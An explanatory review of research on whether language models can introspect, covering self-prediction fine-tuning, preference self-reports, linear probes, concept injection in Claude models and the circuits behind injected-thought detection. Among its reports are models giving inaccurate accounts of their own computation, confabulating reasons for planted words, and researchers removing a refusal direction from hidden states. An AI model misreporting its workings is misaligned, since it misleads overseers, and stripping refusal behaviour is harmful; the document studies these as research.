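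But the same difference also indicates how familiar the input is, since such a network usually reproduces learned patterns better than unlearned ones. During practice, the patterns that matched were largely the ones the first network had learned, so bets based on its accuracy would have been the same as bets based on familiarity. One could separate the two by damaging the first network so that it reproduced a familiar pattern badly. Given how the comparators work, the second network would probably bet low, which would show that its bets follow the first network's performance and not just the stimulus.

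Even then, it would do very little with the information. Nothing goes back to the first network, so a low bet can't change its answer or make it process the pattern again. Pasquali and colleagues assume that second-order representations can guide first-order processing, but say they didn't explore this. Anna can do many things with the thought that her belief is unfounded, whereas the second network's assessment of an answer only produces a bet. This is a good example of monitoring, but the case for calling the assessment a second-order representation would be much stronger if the system also used it to correct itself.

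The case is weaker still for networks without comparators. In a third simulation, of a gambling game with four decks of cards, the second network received input directly from the first network's hidden units and learned from wins and losses. Its bets improved more slowly than the first network's choices with a low learning rate and kept pace with a high one. Pasquali and colleagues say that this second network doesn't represent accuracy, and that its knowledge is in the system but not available to it. The original digit network has the same basic design, so by their later standard it doesn't represent accuracy either, even though it places bets.

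## Testing whether a language model knows itself better than an observer does

Unlike the second network in those experiments, which could only place a high or low bet, a language model can write whole paragraphs about what it believes and why. But it learned to write from text in which people often describe their own minds, so it would probably produce such paragraphs whether or not they were true. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say in *Looking Inward* that researchers currently presume a model's answers to questions about its suffering or desires are an artefact of its training data.

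A model can also describe its own working correctly on one task and wrongly on another. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples from earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down, it reported the steps it had used. When it had to add 36 and 59, it got the right answer, partly through a mechanism that responded to sums near 92, but its account left this mechanism out and included steps it hadn't used. Nobody could have told which account was true from how they sounded, just as raters couldn't when people explained why they had chosen a face.

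### What the test compares

A language model passes the privileged access test only if it reports some fact about itself more accurately than an observer with the same outside information. The observer can be another language model or something much simpler.

Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the numbers that determine how the network computes its hidden states. Researchers can use fine-tuning to give a model a new habit or teach it to answer a new kind of question.

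Another common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a coefficient, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. With coefficients of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0, the hidden state (3, 4) gives 2, which might mean "favourable review", and (1, 5) gives −3, for "unfavourable". A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it.

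Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because that fact is probably in the model's training data or prompt. "I am bad at multiplying three-digit numbers" fails if the training included many corrections of such calculations, since the stronger model could draw the same conclusion from them, but it might pass otherwise.

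In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and the state helps cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that somebody could take a sleeping person's temperature and show her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then says correctly that she has a fever, her fever helped cause the report, but she hasn't introspected. They instead count a process as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation.

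The dispute began with an experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next word a score z, and the program picks a word with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the first 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 62 per cent of the time at 2. Comşa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low.

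Song and colleagues repeated this with four newer models, but asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance.

This shows that the elephant task measures how odd a sentence looks. It is weaker evidence that models lack access to their own states, because the program applies the temperature after the network computes its scores. None of the network's hidden states holds the temperature, so the network could infer it only from the words that came out.

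### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues' experiment was the starting point for much of the later work. They asked models, for example, what the second letter of their answer would be if they were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompts not included in this fine-tuning. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B.

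| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so general ability can't explain both results. More training didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

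In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the answer it would give ("Fuji") without printing it and then working out the second letter. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, or how long a response would be, since they can't compute a long text internally before they reply. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, mentions that the model DeepSeek-R1 similarly couldn't detect the length of its own reasoning.

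Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation gives a model privileged access without any second-order computation. The model needs to represent a mountain, a word and a letter, but not the fact that it would produce the word. Like someone using the transparency method, it would need a further step to form a thought about itself. Fine-tuning could train it to produce the right words for that step without forming the thought.

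*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for the models' advantage. A model might predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two differ in their training or design. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), that research found that models generally predict similar models better, and that they predict themselves no better than similarity alone would lead us to expect. If Anna had an identical twin with the same upbringing, the twin could predict many of Anna's answers by considering what she herself would say. She would do better than a stranger even though she had no access to Anna's thoughts. The test with changed behaviour doesn't rule out this explanation, because the altered GPT-4o was still more like itself than like its earlier version.

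It is also unclear whether the result meets the standard set by Song and colleagues, who cite it as evidence of privileged self-access. Their definition allows the third party to prompt the model. An observer who wants the second letter of Llama's answer can give Llama the original prompt and read the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama for a prediction and is far more accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could run the model instead.

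Self-knowledge would be more useful if it helped people predict what a model will do in other situations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by giving models' explanations of their behaviour to other models, which then tried to predict that behaviour. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different family of models, even when the other family's models were stronger. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the advantage may come from having that text, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, also had an advantage. This is better evidence of useful self-knowledge than predicting a letter, although the advantage could still come from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains.

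### Reporting what drives a choice

People want to know why a model makes a decision as well as what it will decide. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 tasks, each with its own character. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two flats, which differed in five respects such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. An option's score is

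score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each a is how much the option has of one attribute and each w is the weight on that attribute. Suppose only two attributes matter, and Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and size a weight of −50. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 40 = 32, and a flat with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 5 = 27, so he takes the first.

The experiment then went as follows:

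1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training examples.
2. Each model made 50 new choices for each character. From these, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate which weights the model was actually using.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this ten times per character and averaged the replies.
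4. They fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and the weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
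| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning, and the weights behind the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned model and the weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people's reports about their own choices is about 0.80.

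Training in self-report also made the models' reports more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these results are weaker evidence of privileged access, because an outsider might also guess the preferences of a character such as Jean Valjean.

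An outsider who can watch the choices could do well even with the random weights. If the options differ on each attribute by independent, normally distributed amounts, and the model always follows its weights, an observer who sees only ten choices by each character can average how much more of each attribute the chosen option had. These averages would correlate with the weights at about 0.75. Real choices are less consistent, so the observer would do somewhat worse in practice. But ten one-letter choices take less computation to produce than ten lists of five numbers, so the models' reports may not meet Song and colleagues' standard. Singh and colleagues likewise observe that the models have privileged access only compared with an observer who can't sample their choices.

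Plunkett and colleagues raise a different worry. Fine-tuning might have taught the models to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to describe the preferences behind them correctly. The models would then be retrieving a stored description without examining how they decide. Similarly, someone who has often been told she is stubborn can report it truthfully without having noticed it in herself.

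Related research makes this more plausible. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to take risks could report this tendency. Bozoukov and colleagues later found that adding a single pattern to the hidden states can capture this kind of effect. If one pattern makes a model both take risks and call itself a risk-taker, the description is true, but the model needn't have monitored its decisions to produce it.

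The use of characters allows an even simpler explanation. If a model has learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, it can use this fact both to choose his flat and to answer a question about his preferences. Although the question uses the word "you", the model's knowledge could be entirely about Macbeth, and so first-order.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computational structure shared by a model's decision and its self-report. Finding none would support the idea of a stored description. Finding some would be harder to interpret, since knowledge about Macbeth could also feed into both. A stronger test would be to disturb the computation behind a single decision and check whether the model's report of its weights changed to match.

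### Labels that come from hidden states

Other researchers ask models to report on their hidden states more directly. Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to control it. Their reporting task has three stages:

1. A model reads sentences about everyday conduct, some of it immoral. For each sentence, the researchers average the hidden states at one layer and measure how far the average lies along a chosen direction. They label the sentence 0 or 1 according to the result.
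2. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels, but don't explain what the labels mean.
3. The model reads a new sentence and has to predict its label.

For one direction, Ji-An and colleagues used a probe that separates moral from immoral conduct. For others, they used principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, in decreasing order of variation. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and better with the earlier components than the later ones. Still, it did not predict the labels as well as the hidden states would in principle allow. The researchers conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

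Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that are closer to beliefs. They gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" featured in the hidden states while the model reasoned. To do this, they placed each hidden state into a separate run of the same model, in the position of a word that the model had to describe, and checked whether the city's name came up. The "belief dominance" of Paris is then

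hidden states that yield "Paris" / all hidden states examined

If the researchers examined 200 hidden states and 60 yielded "Paris", the dominance of "Paris" would be 0.3. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label new ones. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Llama 3 70B was right 46 to 54 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 42 to 48 per cent. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma was still above chance, but Llama was right only 34 to 35 per cent of the time.

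The researchers also changed Gemma's hidden states without changing the text. When they added a pattern for the false answer, Gemma labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. They take this as evidence that the model monitors its beliefs and doesn't just respond to patterns in the text.

### What the input alone gives away

The researchers calculated these labels from hidden states, but the labels may still be predictable from the text. For example, one of the sentences about conduct is "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". A reader who saw enough labelled examples could work out that the labels separate good conduct from bad, and would then predict them well without knowing anything about the model.

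Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting the probe. The resulting probe still defined a direction in the hidden states, but that direction had no connection to morality. Llama's accuracy at predicting the new labels dropped almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

For the principal components, the researchers fitted probes to the numbers the network starts from, before any layer has combined information from different words. These probes matched or beat Llama when given the same number of examples.

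They then did much the same for belief dominance, giving the probes only the starting numbers for two names from the prompt. These were either the subject and the false answer, such as France and Rome, or the true and false answers, such as Paris and Rome. The probes therefore had no information about any conflict between the two answers.

| Accuracy at predicting dominance | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
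|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe with subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Probe with true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on something simple, such as how common the names are. This comparison is less fair than the one for principal components, because the probes could learn from up to 450 examples and the models from only 30. A probe with 30 examples might have done worse. Still, the results show that much of what the models got right could be predicted from the names alone, so their accuracy doesn't establish privileged access.

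The change in Gemma's labels doesn't establish it either. If Gemma predicts the label from the two names, as the probes do, then adding a pattern for one of those names will change its prediction. The experiment shows only that the prediction depends on hidden states, which is also true of a sentiment readout's output.

The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that models can't monitor themselves. People can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons, but they may still know what they believe. A model might likewise have access to meaningful states but not to a random direction. But the meaningful states in these tasks can often be predicted from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task could still demonstrate privileged access.

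Some later work addresses this problem. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) draws on Song and colleagues to define "strict privileged access" for tasks like Ji-An's. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning, and suggests training a different model to predict the first one's responses. That would be a useful check, but similarity between the two models would again affect the result.

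*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable. Part of its evidence is that a model usually learns to interpret its own hidden states better than another model does. Singh and colleagues think this is because a model already computes with its own hidden states, while a different model first has to learn how to read them. This is a kind of privileged access, but it needn't involve self-monitoring.

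Many of the failures described here come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may do better. But if an observer can predict a test's labels from the text, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a stronger model has self-knowledge, because the model could have reached that score by reading the text well.

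## Testing self-report by planting an internal state

Researchers can change a model's hidden states while keeping the text the same, so that the model can't infer the answer from the text. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it notices anything odd about its own processing, and the model answers "no". The researcher then alters its hidden states and asks again in a fresh conversation, in exactly the same words, and the model answers "yes". Nobody could have predicted the difference from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that such a test meets the privileged access condition by design.

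Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports such tests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He tested nine of the company's Claude models, of which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest and most capable. He finished before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so his figures don't apply to later models.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey's technique is concept injection, which adds a pattern associated with a known concept to a model's hidden states. His main experiment went as follows:

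1. He gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at one layer, just before it began to answer.
2. He did the same with many other words and averaged the results.
3. He subtracted this average from the hidden state for bread. The difference is the concept vector for bread, because the subtraction removes what all the requests have in common.
4. In a new conversation, he explained that he could inject "thoughts" into the model's network. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
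5. While the model processed this question and wrote its answer, he added the concept vector to its hidden states at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.

If h is the original hidden state, v the concept vector and α the strength, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + αv

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the state for bread is (5, 1) and the average is (2, 3), the concept vector is (3, −2). Adding this vector at a strength of 2 changes a hidden state of (3, 4) to (9, 0).

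The injected vector has to be the right strength, because the model often fails to report a weak one and is overwhelmed by a very strong one. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for instance, Opus 4.1 ignored the question and replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Lindsey also warns that a vector may have meanings for the model besides the one the researcher intends.

### Lindsey's four criteria

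For Lindsey, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something that it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description depends on the state, and would change if the state did | A model correctly says that it is a language model, but only because its training taught it to say so |
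| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A model writes several sentences about the sea, then infers from them that the sea is on its mind |
| Metacognitive representation | The description comes from an internal representation of the state itself | A researcher stimulates a model to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word |

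The model in the last row could meet the other three criteria. Its description is true, the description depends on the stimulation, and the influence stays inside the network. But the model did not recognize its own state before it produced the word. The criterion that requires this recognition is close to the requirement of a second-order representation.

Lindsey says he did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. His indirect evidence comes from asking models about injected thoughts, since an impulse to say "bread" wouldn't by itself lead a model to answer "yes". Lindsey infers that something in the network must first register the impulse, or some property of it, such as being unusual in the context. This rules out a direct translation of the concept into a word, but not a mechanism like the rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the hidden state is long enough,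 since that rule also turns a property of the state into an answer.

### How often Claude noticed an injection

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and only then named the right concept. None of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would complete 100 such trials without a false alarm only about one time in twenty, so the real rate is probably very low. The 20 per cent success rate is therefore hard to attribute to guessing, although it was measured at the most favourable setting.

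The required order matters because a model could discover an injected concept by reading its own answer. This may have happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer. Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" while describing its mental state, and only then said that it had noticed something odd. In another case, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept affected what the model wrote, even though the model didn't report it.

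Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be larger than ordinary concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept.

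### Telling thoughts from text, and disowning planted words

Lindsey tested whether an injection just makes a model process its input as though the injected word, such as "bread", were in it. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it in separate trials what word it was thinking about and what the sentence was. All the models did well above chance on both questions, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since researchers already knew that networks hold abstract information apart from the exact words. The model only has to retrieve the abstract information when asked about its thoughts and the exact words when asked for the text.

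Lindsey's third experiment is more interesting because it doesn't tell the model to look for injected thoughts. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its hidden states while it read the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the answer didn't have a similar effect, so the effect depended on the hidden states from before the answer.

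The people in the choice blindness experiments also made up reasons for a planted choice, but they usually missed the switch. Opus 4.1 usually noticed the planted word unless Lindsey had also changed its earlier states. It seems to compare the word in its answer with the word it had been about to produce, and to use the result to accept or reject the answer. Comparison is one of the steps in reflection, but a mechanism could compare two representations of words without representing either as a representation, much as the comparator units did in the networks that placed bets. Changing the earlier states was most effective at a layer just over halfway through the network, rather than two thirds of the way through as for injected thoughts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms to report an injected thought and to recognise a planted word.

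Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about a given word, such as "aquariums," and measured how closely their hidden states matched the vector for that word. In every model, the match was stronger than when he told it not to think about the word. As with people, telling a model not to think of something usually didn't remove the concept completely. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, but not in older models, the pattern faded to its normal level by the last layer, where it could have affected the next word. Lindsey concedes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness, since a model could use the same mechanisms that let it write about a topic on request.

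### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest models whose weights are public. They measured separately whether a model detected an injection and whether it named the right concept. The rates below are averages over several injection strengths and exclude incoherent answers.

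| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models misidentified an injected thought, they favoured common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "cello" for "violin", if they had some information about the thought's content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They think models sometimes name the right concept because injecting a concept makes any model more likely to talk about it.

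They also tested whether detection and identification can change independently. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the question. The researchers replaced this with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. Without an injection, the planted word never led either model to claim that it had detected a thought. Identification fell sharply when the injection stopped at the end of the question, before the model answered.

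These results make it doubtful that models read the content of an injected thought. Some contents may still be easier to detect than others, as Lindsey's results with abstract nouns suggest, but a model could detect them more easily without identifying them. Lindsey thinks that naming the concept needs little explanation once a model has noticed the injection, so the dispute is mainly about how to explain why a model answers "yes" when asked if it notices an injected thought.

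### A push towards "yes"

An injection might produce a "yes" by making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Ely Hahami and colleagues reported in 2025 that this is part of what happens. According to the summary of their finding in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), asking the model whether something has changed partly measures a general shift in its scores towards affirmative answers.

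Lindsey had looked for such a shift by injecting the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. But this control could miss a moderate shift. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 2 points on the question about injected thoughts, and by 8 points on whether people can breathe underwater. A push of 3 points toward "yes" would change the first answer and leave the second unchanged.

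Lederman and Mahowald measured the scores themselves and found that injection made their models less likely to answer "yes" to obvious "no" questions. This is evidence against a uniform shift towards "yes", but injection did make "yes" more likely for questions that resembled the original. At many layers, the models said that *another* model had received an injected thought as often as they said it of themselves. Even at a layer where Qwen reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29 per cent of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16 per cent. An effect remained, because Qwen claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it gave any of these answers, but some of the apparent detections must come from a readiness to agree with this sort of question.

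Hahami and colleagues also avoided the problem by asking the model which of several sentences it was processing when the researchers altered its internal state. A push towards "yes" doesn't favour one sentence over another. According to Zou and colleagues, such a push therefore doesn't explain models' success on a version with ten sentences.

### Prompts that imitate an injection

Even if a model isn't just agreeing, it might have noticed only that something is strange. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my hidden states" and "my current state is unusual" are always true or false together, so his results can't show which one the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition. They didn't alter the hidden states but began the question with a text telling the model that it was obsessed with, for example, sushi. This makes the model's state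 unusual through ordinary reading.

They ran the test in two forms. In the two-way form, the model could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they frequently described the gaslight trials as injections. This is only weak evidence of confusion, because the two-way form had no option for reporting that the oddity was in the text. The three-way form added that option. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's results in the two-way form but failed the three-way form.

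Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because it requires access to their hidden states. For the open models, the results are good evidence that a model can correctly answer "yes" without recognising that an intervention took place. They are weaker evidence against second-order representation, since a model could represent its own state without being able to tell what caused it.

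Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective if the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the network doesn't translate it directly into an answer. Whether the last condition holds depends on what happens inside the network.

### The effects of training, and a circuit for "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They first varied the prompt. When the prompt penalised the model for mentioning any concept, it still detected some injections, with no false alarms. This makes it unlikely that the model answers "yes" just so that it can mention the injected concept.

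The ability depended heavily on how developers had trained the model. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant, often by training it to imitate good answers and then to favour the better answer in a pair. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not one had been planted. Lindsey had also found that base models couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Macar and colleagues then tested versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of training. The model first succeeded after the training on pairs. To find out why, they took the version that had only learned to imitate and trained it further in several ways.

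| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pairs, favouring the better answer | +14.4 |
| Pairs, favouring the worse answer | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |

A negative figure means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there wasn't one. The subject of the pairs made little difference, since the model could still tell the trials apart when any one subject was left out. So the ability seems to be a side effect of learning to prefer some answers to others, and doesn't seem to require examples about injected thoughts.

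Other training seems to hide the ability to detect planted states. Models learn to refuse some requests, and researchers can weaken this habit by removing one direction from the hidden states. When Macar and colleagues did this to Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. They also trained a single fixed pattern and added it to the network. Detection rose by 75 percentage points for concepts they hadn't used in the training, without more false alarms. A small change can therefore greatly increase detection, but it is unclear how much of the ability was there before the training.

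Macar and colleagues then asked whether some concept vectors just point in a "yes" direction. If so, a vector that pushes the model towards "yes" should push it towards "no" when reversed. They made pairs of opposite directions by subtracting one easily detected concept from another, in both orders. In 23 per cent of these pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, although one direction did account for a substantial part of the difference between concepts the model detected and those it missed.

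The circuit they describe has two stages:

1. Some features of the network, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as an injection disturbs the hidden states. Different concepts activate different carriers.
2. The carriers suppress a common set of features in later layers. These "gate" features normally push the model to answer "no", so suppressing them lets it answer "yes".

They found no such circuit in base models. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings. The two parts also resemble Leslie's account of false beliefs, in which a child has to suppress a default answer to give the right one. But suppressing a default doesn't require thinking about one's own states, so the similarity isn't evidence of a second-order representation.

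### Reporting where the change was

Zou and colleagues point out that Macar and colleagues found their features with a separately trained approximation of parts of the network, which may not match exactly what the network does. They also object to using another language model to judge free-form answers. Their own task avoids both problems. A model reads a list of ten words, each with a label. They inject a concept vector at one of the ten positions or make no change, and the model has to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They score only the first piece of the answer, which the model produces before it has written anything it could use as a clue.

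They tested three small models with six sets of labels, such as digits in order or letters in shuffled order. With the digits in order, they also tried random patterns of the same size as the concept vectors.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position after a concept injection, average of all label sets | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Right "none" without an injection, average of all label sets | 89% | 63% | 88% |
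| Right position after a concept injection, digits in order | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Right position after a random pattern, digits in order | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0% |

Guessing the position at random would be right 10 per cent of the time. In a further control, the researchers put an out-of-place word in the list without changing the hidden states, and the models named its position on at most 11 per cent of trials. So the models were responding to something inside the network and not to an odd word.

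Some results were worse than the averages suggest. With shuffled digits, Llama wrongly reported a position on 26 of the 30 lists that the researchers had left alone. The test concepts also favoured the models, because Zou and colleagues chose them from the 300 in each model's vocabulary that the model located best.

The models reported random patterns no more often than they raised false alarms. This rules out a detector that responds only to the length of the hidden state, which would report random patterns about as often as concepts of the same size. Zou and colleagues also take the result as evidence against any general anomaly detector, but that seems too strong. The models may detect anomalies only along directions that their later layers use, as Lindsey had suggested, and still be unable to tell an injection from an odd prompt.

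To find the mechanism, Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those the same heads produced in another run on the same text. In each model, replacing the outputs of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers changed how often the model reported a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped determine which position it reported.

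They tested this division by combining the gate heads' outputs from one run with the router heads' outputs from another. In some trials, the injection was at different positions in the two runs, such as position 3 for the gate heads and position 7 for the router heads. The models output the router heads' position on 38 to 40 per cent of these trials and the gate heads' position on only 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models mostly stopped outputting positions, even if the router heads still carried the right one.

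Gate heads also help explain why some concepts are easier to locate. The changes that reached these heads were only 4 to 22 per cent larger for the easier concepts. The concepts differed more in how well the heads' settings lined up with those changes. So a model may miss an injection because its heads' settings match the change poorly, rather than because the change is small.

### Do these circuits meet the fourth criterion?

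Zou and colleagues claim indirect evidence that the network processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before it answers. Supplying the router heads with the position of an injection isn't enough to produce the position's label when the gate heads' outputs come from a run without an injection. It would be enough if the network translated the injection directly into the label.

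This is good evidence against a direct translation, like the one in Lindsey's example of "love". But an extra stage between a signal and a report doesn't make the signal a representation of a representation. A burglar alarm can have one part that decides whether to sound and another that shows which window is open, and disabling the first will silence the alarm whatever the second shows. Macar and colleagues' circuit doesn't settle the question either, because its carriers and gates could be a chain of relays from a disturbance to the word "yes".

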